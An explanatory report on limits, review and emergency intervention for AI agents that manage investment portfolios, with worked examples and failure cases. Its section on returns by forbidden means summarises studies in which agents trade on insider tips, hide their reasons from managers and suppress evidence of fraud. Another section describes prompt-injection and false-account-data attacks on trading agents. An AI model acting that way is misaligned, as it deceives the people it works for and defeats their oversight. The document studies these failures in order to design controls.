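# Bounded autonomy for AI agents that manage investment portfolios: limits, human review and intervention in market shocks

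## How automated portfolio management works

Automated portfolio management is the use of software to choose what an investment portfolio holds and to place the necessary trades. The software can be as simple as a rule that runs once a month. It can also be a portfolio agent, a program that decides on trades and places them without anyone approving each one. Portfolio agents are now usually built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under bounded autonomy, the agent trades freely within set limits, and people review its work at intervals and can intervene when markets break down.

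### Target allocation, drift and rebalancing

Most portfolios start from a target allocation, which is the percentage of the money meant for each kind of asset. For example, a $100,000 portfolio might start with 60% in company shares and 40% in bonds, which are loans to governments or companies. These percentages change as prices move, which investors call drift. If shares fall 30%, they drop from $60,000 to $42,000. If the bonds stay at $40,000, shares then make up only 51.2% of the $82,000 portfolio.

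Rebalancing means trading back towards the target allocation. Sixty per cent of $82,000 is $49,200, and the portfolio holds $42,000 of shares, so the manager sells $7,200 of bonds and buys $7,200 of shares. In any portfolio, the amount of an asset to buy is its target percentage of the current total minus the current holding, and a negative result means selling.

The rule has made the manager buy shares after they fell. If shares return to their original price, the rebalanced portfolio ends at about $103,100, against $100,000 without rebalancing. If they fall another 20% instead, it ends at $72,160, against $73,600. So rebalancing does not guarantee a higher return. The better reason to do it is to keep risk near the level the owner chose, especially when prices rise. After a 50% gain in shares, the original portfolio would be worth $130,000, with 69.2% in shares. An owner who wanted 60%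 would be taking considerably more risk than intended unless the manager sold $12,000 of shares.

Trading costs money, so managers usually wait to rebalance until an asset has moved a certain distance from its target, called the tolerance band. For example, if the target for shares is 60% and the band is five percentage points either side, shares can make up 55% to 65% of the portfolio without triggering rebalancing, and 51.2% is well outside that range.

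Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its latest peak, as a percentage of that peak. The portfolio in the example peaked at $100,000 and is now worth $82,000, so its drawdown is 18%, and it needs a gain of about 22% to return to its peak. The peak can be higher than the amount the owner put in. A portfolio that grew from $100,000 to $120,000 and then fell back to $100,000 has a drawdown of 16.7%, although its owner has lost none of the original money.

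### Robo-advisers, quantitative programs and language-model agents

A rule-based robo-adviser does little beyond the arithmetic above. The customer answers questions about age, aims and tolerance for loss, a formula turns the answers into a target allocation, and the software rebalances when an asset's share of the portfolio moves outside its band. The same holdings and prices always produce the same trades, so anyone can check them with a spreadsheet.

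Quantitative trading programs go further, because they try to predict prices. Their designers choose the data, fit a statistical model to it and let the program trade on the output. Professional investors have long had such tools, some of which trade within milliseconds, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The model can be very hard to interpret, but it is fixed, so an engineer can run it again on the same data, or on twenty years of old prices, and see what it does. This helps a supervisor, but repeatable behaviour can still be dangerous. In the "quant meltdown" of 2007, according to the same report, a number of quantitative funds rushed to sell at the same time and took deep losses.

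*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies published up to September 2026 and divides the typical agent built on a language model into four parts. Perception takes in text, numbers and charts. Memory holds earlier trades and their results. A reasoning step uses both to propose an action, and an execution step turns the action into orders. The results go back into memory and the loop repeats. Conventional quantitative models, by contrast, typically output a predicted price or return without a chain of reasoning.

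Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs three Claude agents from a laptop on his kitchen table, according to the Wall Street Journal report. One scans the market for promising stocks and funds, another checks open positions before each day's close, and the third writes a weekly performance report.

The language model adds judgement on open-ended inputs. This judgement is not needed to buy energy stocks when oil prices rise, a rule that a programmer could have coded decades ago. Another use in that report, watching the president's social-media posts for market signals, is much harder to code because nobody can list in advance every phrase that might matter. The model's judgement is not necessarily good. The report cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which AI models asked for a general investment strategy recommended concentrated portfolios, highly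 valued stocks and the companies with the most press coverage. Their picks did not appear to beat passive benchmarks.

An agent built on a language model loses repeatable behaviour. The model usually generates its answer by drawing at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to a different trade on a second run. The company that supplies the model may also replace it with a new version. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a CFA Institute blog article, describes "prompt drift", in which seemingly minor edits to an agent's instructions produce disproportionately large changes in what it does, and ranks it among the most persistent problems in deployed systems. This is evidence about edited instructions and doesn't measure how much an agent varies when nothing has changed. But it is relevant to supervision because people who supervise an agent will want to edit its instructions.

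Good results from tests on past data also deserve some suspicion. A language model may have learned from its training text how markets moved in 2020, which would make a test on 2020 prices too easy. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that tested an agent through a full cycle of decisions and trades. Only 50 of these reported keeping their data in time order when they split it for testing, and only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

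A language-model agent can trade as predictably as a robo-adviser if its owner tells it to write a plain 60/40 rebalancing rule and run that. But the language model then contributes nothing to the trading itself, because it can help or harm only when it is allowed to use discretion.

### Limits, periodic review and emergency intervention

Bounded autonomy tries to preserve an agent's discretion while limiting what it can do. Suppose the owner of the $100,000 portfolio hands it to an agent. The first step is an investment policy statement, which sets the portfolio's aims, permitted assets and risk limits. Some of these limits become hard limits, which code or the broker enforces so that the agent cannot exceed them. The owner might allow six named funds, forbid borrowing and cap any single order at $10,000. Other bounds are soft targets, which the agent may miss if it reports and explains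 the miss. For example, the owner could set a target of keeping shares between 55% and 65% of the portfolio.

The agent then trades. In a periodic review, for example every three months, the owner examines what the agent did and considers whether its limits, model or instructions should change.

An emergency response begins with a trigger, a measured condition such as a 15% drawdown. The trigger can lead to a halt, a forced sale or an override. A halt stops new orders but leaves existing holdings in place, so the portfolio continues to rise and fall with the market. A forced sale automatically turns holdings into cash, which prevents further losses but gives up any recovery. An override is a person's decision that replaces what the agent or its rules would have done.

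The most common tool for a forced sale is the stop-loss order, a standing instruction to a broker to sell a holding once its price falls to a set level. In its usual form, the order then sells at whatever price the market offers, which may be below that level. Someone who bought a fund at $50 might set the stop at $45. If bad news arrives overnight and the fund opens at $40, the owner gets about $40.

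An exchange pause is a temporary stop in trading that a market imposes on everyone, for one security or for all of them. It is easy to confuse with halting a single agent, which still lets the owner sell by hand. During an exchange pause, the owner cannot sell the affected securities on that market, and stop-loss orders cannot execute there.

The case for delegating on these terms depends on limits capping the damage from any fault, review catching slow faults (such as an agent edging into riskier holdings over several months), and emergency intervention catching fast ones. If all three work, the owner doesn't need to trust the agent very much.

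If the 30% fall happened overnight, shares would make up 51.2% of the portfolio by morning. That is below the band, so the agent's instructions would call for buying $7,200 of them. But the drawdown would be 18%, past the 15% trigger, so the halt would block the purchase. The two rules would conflict even though both worked as written. The owner has to decide which rule takes priority, preferably before a crash.

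### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Robinhood, an American brokerage app for ordinary investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. At launch they could trade only shares (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood's first example of a use was rebalancing, in which a long-term investor has the agent look for sectors where the portfolio holds too much or too little, then trade to correct it. A Robinhood executive said in Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) that some people were already using agents this way. The agent can trade only the money in a separate account, and under Robinhood's terms the customer bears the losses.

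Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had one and announced agents built into the app, which need no technical set-up. The latest figures, from the third-quarter results that Robinhood (2026) published on 27 October, are about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades since launch. The number of new customers a week roughly doubled after the September announcement, from under 7,000 over the summer to about 12,000.

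These are still small numbers for Robinhood. The 200,000 customers are about 0.7% of the 28.7 million with money in their accounts. In 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agent accounts held over $250 million. That is roughly $1,250 per customer and less than 0.1% of the $396 billion on the platform. Robinhood's conventional automated advisory service has 350,000 customers and over $2 billion.

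The figures also suggest that rebalancing is a minor use of these accounts. In five months, agents have traded more than six times what their accounts now hold. Restoring the 60/40 portfolio after a 30% crash takes purchases and sales together worth less than a fifth of its value, and crashes like that are rare. Some of the volume may be options, which can inflate the total, but most of it looks like active trading. In July a Robinhood vice president told The Information that customers were largely experimenting. Some pitted agents against each other, and some seemed to use the accounts mainly for research.

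Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood's own announcement gives that number for uses of its tools, which include market-data sources, so it isn't a count of trades. An agent account also doesn't always mean the customer has delegated trading decisions. In the built-in version, manual approval of each trade is on by default, so the agent only proposes trades unless the customer switches approval off.

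Among other brokers, Public began rolling out agents in March and reached all its users in August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*. Moomoo followed in April. Its American chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the product, told the Wall Street Journal that agents might handle some 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. Webull, eToro and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. Chen (2026), in *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries*, reported in December that Interactive Brokers lets eligible clients authorise agents to trade shares and options worldwide without confirming each order. Zacks' *Schwab Accelerates AI Adoption* describes the Interactive Brokers rollout as limited, with agents confined to dedicated partitions of the account.

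Charles Schwab, which holds $13.33 trillion for its clients, far more than Robinhood, has been much warier. In late October it was blocking agents that tried to log in on clients' behalf (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). In November it announced an official route for agents, a pilot for selected clients who use Claude. According to *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* (Charles Schwab, 2026), the client stays in the loop when the AI prepares and places trades, so this too falls short of a portfolio agent.

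Institutions such as pension funds have long experience with quantitative programs but are at an earlier stage with language-model agents, which CFA Institute describes them as exploring. The most developed plan it discusses is a 2026 paper by Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, who design an organisation of about fifty specialised agents. Some estimate future returns and others build portfolios, and they criticise and vote on one another's work as an investment committee would. Another agent compares past forecasts with what happened and rewrites the others' code and instructions. An investment policy statement governs the whole system, and a human oversees it. CFA Institute's article argues that the paper understates the gap between this prototype and a system an institution could run, and that the human overseer cannot yet be a purely passive safeguard.

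## Failures the arrangement is designed against

The argument for bounded autonomy has three premises: limits cap the damage from any fault, periodic review catches slow faults, and emergency intervention catches fast ones. Here, a fault is slow if most of its damage would come after the next scheduled review, and fast if most would come before it, so the same fault can be slow under weekly reviews and fast under yearly ones.

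Some faults are too fast even for emergency intervention. An agent can place an order in under a second, and a trigger such as a 15% drawdown responds only to losses that have already happened. If the whole loss comes from one order, limits are the only protection. If the agent repeats its mistake, intervention can also reduce the loss by stopping the agent after fewer orders. The worst loss is then roughly the number of orders placed multiplied by the most that one order can lose, which limits reduce.

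| Fault | Where it starts | How fast it does damage | Control meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction or wrong order size | The instructions, or the agent's record of its own holdings | Seconds | Cap on each order or transfer |
| Wrong or stale data | Data feeds and tests on past prices | Seconds to months | Order caps, then review of the data |
| False news | Outside sources | Minutes | Confirmation of stories, order caps, a halt |
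| Concentrated or unsuitable holdings | The model's preferences | Months | Position caps and review |
| Returns by forbidden means | The goal the agent pursues | One trade, which may stay hidden for months | List of permitted assets, review of independent records |
| Changed behaviour after an update | The model's provider or the owner | Seconds to months | Testing before the change, a halt, review |
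| Selling in step with other agents | The market | Minutes | A halt or an exchange pause |

### A transfer of the wrong size

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. According to ForkLog, Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it $50,000 on 20 February 2026 and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that he also told it to "make no mistakes". Strangers created a token in the bot's name and sent it 5% of the supply. The bot often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and gave it to people on X who asked for money.

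On 22 February the bot tried to give someone about $300 but sent its entire holding of the token. The bot's post put the value at a quarter of a million dollars. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* gives a higher figure in its title, and Pash estimated about $450,000. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for about $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers for such a large sale. So $250,000 is a reasonable working figure, but nobody could have sold the tokens for that much that day.

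In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the agent's mistake to a crash. A software error had made the agent's previous session impossible to load, so he started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it recovered its habit of tipping strangers, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens, which it had never written to a file. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

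According to the creator, the agent understood the task but transferred the wrong amount because its data about its own holdings was stale. Finder instead presents the case as a system misreading a plain-language instruction, but the creator's account is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent everything it held.

If code outside the agent had capped each transfer at 2% of the holdings, one transfer could have lost at most $5,000 at a value of $250,000, or $9,000 at Pash's figure of $450,000. A cap that rejected oversized transfers, rather than shrinking them, would have stopped this one and still allowed the intended $300 tip. The code wouldn't have needed to detect the memory problem, which is the main advantage of a hard limit.

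A cap on each transfer doesn't limit the total, though. If the agent had made the same mistake ten times, sending 2% of the remaining tokens each time, it would have lost 18.3% of the original holding, or about $46,000. The owner also needs a cap on the daily total.

A weekly review would not have prevented the transfer, because the first one would have fallen on 27 February, five days after the tokens had gone. Much closer attention did not prevent it either. Pash had checked on the agent on the morning of the transfer, restarted it himself and told it to carry on. He learned of the transfer when people began tagging him online. A drawdown trigger would also have fired too late. A review could have led him to fix the memory problem before the next crash, but that would have helped only with later errors.

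Lobstar Wilde had no broker, and most of what it lost was a windfall from strangers. An agent confined to a brokerage account may be unable to give its holdings away, but it can still place an order a hundred times too large. People also place oversized orders by mistake, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

In a team of agents, one agent's misreading can also spread to the others. A CFA Institute article gives the example of an agent that misinterprets the investment policy statement. Later agents treat its output as fact, so they all share the error by the time they vote. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't reliably help. Studies cited in the article find that reviewing agents tend to endorse the work they review, particularly when they share an underlying model.

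### Wrong data and false news

A data fault can begin before the agent places its first trade. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule on 2026 prices. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline reported good earnings or a raised outlook, and bet against it after bad earnings or a lowered outlook. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market closed, so the test traded on them at prices from before the news. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

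At $10,000 a trade, the faulty test shows a profit of about $14,200 over 444 trades, and the corrected one shows a loss of about $3,100 over 458. An owner who believed the faulty test would trade on a losing rule, and every order could be well within the limits. Reviewers therefore need to catch the error, and someone has to check the timestamps because repeating the test on the same data will produce the same false profit.

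False news works faster, because an agent that reads headlines can trade on a false one before anyone corrects it. Wang's results suggest agents are exposed to this. The benchmark covered 91 runs of six models, each choosing among 56 large American companies. All five models that traded more than a few times favoured the stocks with the most positive news. Yet the news score had almost no relationship with returns over the next five days (a rank correlation of 0.004, where 1 is a perfect match). In further tests with two of the models, the agents earned as much with no headlines, or with headlines about a different company.

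The swapped headlines are the closest thing here to a documented case of false news, and they did no measurable harm on average. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents traded once a week in calm and volatile markets alike, and a mismatched earnings story is much less alarming than a false report of a bank failure. An owner whose agent earns nothing from headlines could remove them. A less drastic control is to let the agent act only on confirmed stories, though it would then act later. Wang's software marks a story as confirmed when a regulatory filing, the company's own release or two independent outlets carry it.

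### Drift into concentrated or unsuitable holdings

Slow faults are harder to see because each trade looks reasonable. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, the working paper behind the Wall Street Journal's warning about concentrated portfolios, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several language models by asking questions an ordinary household might ask. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. If Nvidia's price halved, the portfolio would lose 9% to 10% of its value from that holding alone. The portfolio became more concentrated as ChatGPT continued to manage it, and the researchers saw the same pattern with Claude, Grok and Gemini models from 2025.

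The recommended companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. Large companies get more coverage anyway, so this gap alone doesn't prove that coverage drives the choice, although the researchers' other tests point that way. Wang's benchmark supports this, because every company on its list was large and the agents still leaned towards the ones in the news, though it measured how positive the news was rather than how much there was. The portfolios in the household study beat the S&P 500, but Carlin and colleagues found no statistically significant excess return after adjusting for the kinds of stock involved.

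The experience of Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a Claude trading agent, looks like a counterexample. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026), his agent kept choosing large, established companies that would barely move in a week, and he repeatedly overrode it to make it take more risk. Both cases show a preference for big, familiar names. The resulting risk depends on which names the agent chooses, what the owner asks for, and what the owner does during a review, which in this case was to push the risk up.

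A diversified portfolio can also be wrong for its owner. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. The portfolios were moderately diversified, equivalent to about five or six equal holdings. But for most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the recommendation. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly at all. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the information more evenly. Letting the models search the web made portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

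A bold 30-year-old and a bold 64-year-old who needs the money next year should not get similar portfolios. A position cap would fix the Nvidia problem on the day the owner set it, but it doesn't account for the owner's approaching retirement. Only review can catch an unsuitable portfolio, and only if the reviewer compares the holdings with the owner's circumstances as well as with the limits.

### Returns by forbidden means

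The easiest way for an agent to meet a target for returns may be one that the law or its owner forbids. According to Finder, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 regulatory report that badly designed reward functions could lead agents to make decisions that harm investors.

The best-known demonstration is from 2023, when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional company under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, traded on it and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager, although the prompt did not tell it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the company's instructions substantially affected how often the model traded on the tip. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a later study of models misusing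 customers' money, reported failed attempts to replicate part of the Apollo result.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models differ greatly on the same test. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes reruns in which GPT and Claude models categorically refused to trade on the tip, while DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models often did trade. How often models from these four families traded varied widely when the researchers changed superficial details such as names and formatting, so a single test of one of them is weak evidence of what it will do with a slightly different prompt.

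*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the insider-trading scenario on seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. A single agent traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. A team of three, with one agent to gather information, one to plan and one to decide, did so in 68.2%. In about nine in ten of the reports that followed such a trade, the agents concealed the real reason, and nearly all of those agents kept up the story when the manager asked directly. The models were Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek versions from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't carry over to current ones. The gap between single agents and teams is more worrying, because some investors are building teams. Training on general examples of honesty, with no insider trading in them, helped a great deal. Combined with a second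 stage in which a smaller honest model supervised the larger one, it cut the share of team runs with sustained deception from 62% to 15%.

A model that refuses to commit an obvious crime may still be dishonest about other things. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 tasks. Each task had a neutral version and one that added pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting goals. With these additions, the models misrepresented what they knew or had done in 72.7% of finance and management tasks, more than 50 percentage points above the neutral rate. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on long tasks, but its rate still rose from 1.5% in the neutral versions to 47.8% in the others.

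A further test by Xu and colleagues suggests that models which refuse insider trading deceive so often here because the set-up is less obvious. With a single reward on offer, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of cases. When the researchers added three more inducements, deception fell to 19.3% and open refusals rose to 57%, apparently because the model detected the set-up. The insider-trading scenario is also very obvious, and it has been public since 2023, so later models may well have encountered it in training. An ordinary bonus for good quarterly returns is much less conspicuous. Not every model gives in to such pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that twelve models with performance targets broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model.

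Shkolnikov objects that none of this shows a model with deceptive aims of its own, since the prompt supplies the role, the goal and the tempting circumstances. That seems right about the 2023 experiment. But in Shkolnikov's tests, two newer open-weight models leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for one and 13 for the other. Concealment is a problem for an investor whether it comes from the prompt or from the model's own aims, although the remedy may differ. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar distinction between harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, where it pursues its own motives. Better instructions could fix harmful compliance, but an owner facing agentic misalignment should probably change models.

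A reviewer who reads only the agent's report will miss a trade that the report misdescribes. The reviewer also needs the broker's trade records and a log of the information the agent received before each trade, and the agent must not be able to edit either. Rivasseau and Fung (2026) found in *I must delete the evidence* that most of 16 recent models chose to suppress evidence of fraud when this served the company's profits. Hard limits also help because an agent that may hold only broad funds has little use for a tip about one company.

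### Changes to the model or its instructions

A small edit to an agent's prompt can move a lot of money. Wang added one rule to the prompt of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, asking it to hold 30% cash when markets looked uncertain or bad. The share of the portfolio in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, or about $30,000 of a $100,000 portfolio, with a drop in all six pairs of runs. This edit was deliberate and reduced the largest drawdown by 9.4 points, but a careless one could move just as much money in the wrong direction.

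The effect of replacing the model is less predictable. On the *DecepEval* tasks with inducements, Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived in 66.6% of tool-use tasks and 28% of coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer and more capable, deceived in 36.2% of tool-use tasks and 68.1% of coding tasks. An owner who upgraded would have got an agent that was more honest when using tools but less honest when coding.

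Such a change is hard to detect from returns. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If an agent does four points worse after an update, the update may not be the cause. The share held in stocks is more informative, because the cash rule moved it the same way every time.

An update can also cause damage immediately. In 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders. The owner should therefore test a new model or prompt before the agent trades with it. This is not always possible when the provider makes the change, so a quarterly review could come months after the agent's behaviour shifted.

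### Selling in step with other agents

An agent can follow its instructions and still lose money because thousands of others are doing the same thing. In the Hindustan Times version of a Wall Street Journal report, Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader, says that agents searching the same public data could crowd into similar positions. If they all try to sell at once, the price falls before most of them can. The usual precedent is the "quant meltdown" of 2007.

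Some evidence counts against this worry, but it is weak for retail agents. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of hedge funds using AI moved together less than those of other hedge funds. But hedge funds have reason to build their own models and keep them private, whereas retail customers mostly connect to the same few chatbots, which seem to favor the same few stocks.

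An owner's limits apply only to the owner's agent. They can keep its holdings small enough for the portfolio to survive a mass sell-off, and halting the agent can keep it from adding to the selling, but only an exchange pause can stop everyone else.

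## Hard limits, soft targets and instructions

The instruction to "make no mistakes" did not stop the transfer that emptied Lobstar Wilde's wallet, but a cap in code would have. Whether a limit caps the damage from a fault therefore depends on how the owner imposes it. The owner can impose the same limit as a hard limit, a soft target or an instruction.

Suppose the agent managing the $100,000 portfolio, which has a $10,000 cap on single orders, tries to place a $12,000 order. If the cap is a hard limit, it blocks the order regardless of the agent's reasons. If the cap is a soft target, the order goes through with an explanation of the extra $2,000. If the cap is an instruction (a sentence in the agent's prompt), it works only if the model reads it correctly and follows it.

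A soft target is much stronger than an instruction only if something other than the agent measures how far the agent misses it. Models under pressure were often deceptive in Xu and colleagues' tests, so an agent that reports its own misses may leave some out. Code can compare each order with the target and record the difference, so that the agent only has to explain it.

Hard limits also have a weakness, because they restrict only what the code measures. The agent could avoid the cap on single orders, for example, by splitting its $12,000 order in two.

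### How instructions fail

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives customers a sample instruction to rebalance "my portfolio" to 20% in one stock and 80% in another. The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one. If a customer has $100,000 at Robinhood, including $5,000 in the agent's account, 20% of "my portfolio" could mean either $20,000 or $1,000. If the agent chose $20,000, the hard limit of a separate account would protect the other $95,000, but the agent would still spend the whole $5,000 on the first stock.

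Attackers can also plant instructions in the news stories and web pages that an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this on Steward, their open-source system in which nine language-model agents run a portfolio of American shares and funds. They took the recorded inputs from ten mornings and added a hostile item, such as an order to put 45% of the portfolio into one stock. The agent that sets the portfolio followed none of the 30 planted items, and it identified 23 of them as injected and refused them.

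That is a good result for the model's judgement, but 30 trials can't rule out an occasional failure. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites tests on general-purpose agents in which planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have replaced both and may have lower rates. Steward doesn't depend on these rates, because its software discards any target above 20% of the portfolio. The 45% order would have failed even if the agent had obeyed it.

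### Citigroup's 711 warnings

People ignore instructions and warnings too. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader had used the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, according to the final notice from the FCA (2024), which regulates financial firms in Britain.

The order system responded with 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that displayed only 18 lines at a time. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* separates these into 65 hard blocks and 646 soft ones. The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading them all, which the system allowed. A second window then showed the basket's total value with a prompt for final confirmation, and the order still went ahead.

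Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the basket, including $248 billion stopped by two hard blocks. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions through the day. The trader tried to cancel, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. Two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.7 million.

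Hard blocks therefore provided almost all of the protection, but they covered too little. The Bank of England points out that Citigroup had no hard block on an order's total value, which would have stopped the entire basket. A cap of, say, $1 billion would still have allowed the intended sale, which was far smaller.

Trading agents also receive warnings they can dismiss, like the pop-up. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool that places the order. An agent can read 711 warnings in full, which the trader had little chance of doing. But a warning restrains the agent only if the agent acts on it, so in practice it is another instruction.

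### The path of one order

Steward is a useful example of hard limits because its developers describe every check between the agent's idea and the broker. Suppose it runs the $100,000 portfolio, and its portfolio manager agent wants to put 15% into a chip maker whose shares cost $50. The agent fills in a form instead of writing an order, giving the stock, the target percentage, its reasons, how confident it is and what would prove the idea wrong.

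Code turns the form into a planned purchase with a stop-loss price. If no agent has suggested a stop-loss price, the code sets it two average true ranges below the purchase price. The average true range is the stock's typical daily price movement, including overnight jumps. If the purchase price is $50 and the average true range is $1.50, the stop-loss price is $47.

The plan then meets a set of blocking rules. They reject any purchase that would do one of the following:

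- spend more cash than the account holds
- take one position above 20% of the portfolio
- take one sector above 40%
- take net exposure (holdings that gain when the market rises, minus those that gain when it falls) above 90%
- leave the new holding without a stop-loss price
- add to the portfolio on a day when it has already lost 3%

Suppose an agent proposes to put 15% of a portfolio into technology shares. If the portfolio is 70% invested and has 20% in technology, the purchase would raise the total invested to 85% and the technology share to 35%, so the code would allow it. If the portfolio already had 30% in technology, the purchase would raise that share to 45%, and the code would reject it.

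A language model acting as risk manager reviews the plans that pass the coded rules. It can reject or shrink a plan, but it can't approve one that the rules have blocked. If it fails to give a usable answer, the system rejects the plan. The model's approval isn't a hard limit, since the model can be wrong, but a mistaken approval can only let through a plan that has already passed the rules.

Just before placing the order, code drops it if the market price has moved more than 5% from the planned price. The code also reduces the purchase so that a sale at the stop would lose no more than 0.5% of the portfolio, or $500. At a loss of $3 a share, that allows 166 shares for $8,300, compared with the 300 shares for $15,000 that the agent requested. The order then goes to the broker, and once it fills, the system places the stop-loss order.

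A sale at $47 would lose $498. If the chip maker opened at $40 after bad news, the loss would be about $1,660, so the $500 is only an estimate. The only certain limit on the loss is the $8,300 the portfolio paid for the shares.

All of these checks need correct data about the portfolio's holdings. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an earlier attack test, TradeTrap, in which researchers fed a trading agent false information about its account. The agent's use of the account's capacity rose from 21% to 647%, and a gain of 0.91% became a loss of 61%. A cap that relied on the same false figures could have allowed every trade, so the code should take holdings directly from the broker's records.

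The blocking rules also apply only to purchases. If a stock at 20% of the portfolio doubles while everything else stays flat, it grows to 33% of the portfolio, and no rule on this list would trigger a sale.

### A policy statement with both kinds of limit

The investment policy statement that Ang, Azimbayev and Kim wrote for their institutional design combines hard limits with soft targets. Their agents choose a target allocation instead of individual trades. Two hard limits restrict the portfolio to 18 kinds of asset and cap its expected tracking error at 6%. Tracking error measures how far a portfolio's yearly returns tend to stray from those of a benchmark, here a 60/40 mix of shares and bonds. If the portfolio had a tracking error of 6% and the same average return as the benchmark, its return would be within six percentage points of the benchmark's in roughly two years out of three.

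The soft targets are a return of 3–4% above inflation, a volatility of 8–12% and a maximum drawdown of 25%. Volatility measures how much the portfolio's returns vary from year to year. The agents may miss these targets if they flag the miss in a memo to the investment committee.

Ang and colleagues place this arrangement on a scale of human control that Johnson and colleagues published in 2017. Its five levels are direct, augmented, parametric, goal-oriented and mission-capable. In Ang and colleagues' examples, a person with direct control picks the model that forecasts returns. With parametric control, the person picks the methods for building portfolios and the bounds on their settings. With goal-oriented control, the person writes the policy statement and the agents do the rest. The same software can move along this scale as the owner changes the limits. If the owner of a 60/40 portfolio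 set a hard limit of 59–61% in shares, the agent would have little to do except rebalance.

In an example run in March 2026, the agents missed two soft targets. Expected volatility was 7.54%, below the 8% minimum. The simulated drawdown for the same fixed allocation over 1996–2026 was 25.6%, slightly over the 25% maximum.

Volatility was low because the agents judged that the economy was late in its cycle, and the agent acting as chief investment officer chose not to add riskier assets just to reach 8% volatility. The expected return of 6.87% still met the owner's target, since it is about 3.9 percentage points above inflation if inflation rises to the 3% that the agents expected. Ang and colleagues give no comparable reason for the drawdown and note only that the memo would discuss this sort of miss.

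This mix of assets also could not meet both targets at any level of risk. Adding risk to raise volatility to 8% would have deepened the drawdown to about 27%, if both grew in proportion. Moving money into cash until the drawdown was 25% would have cut volatility to about 7.4%. If both targets had been hard limits, the software would have had to reject the mix, although another mix might have passed.

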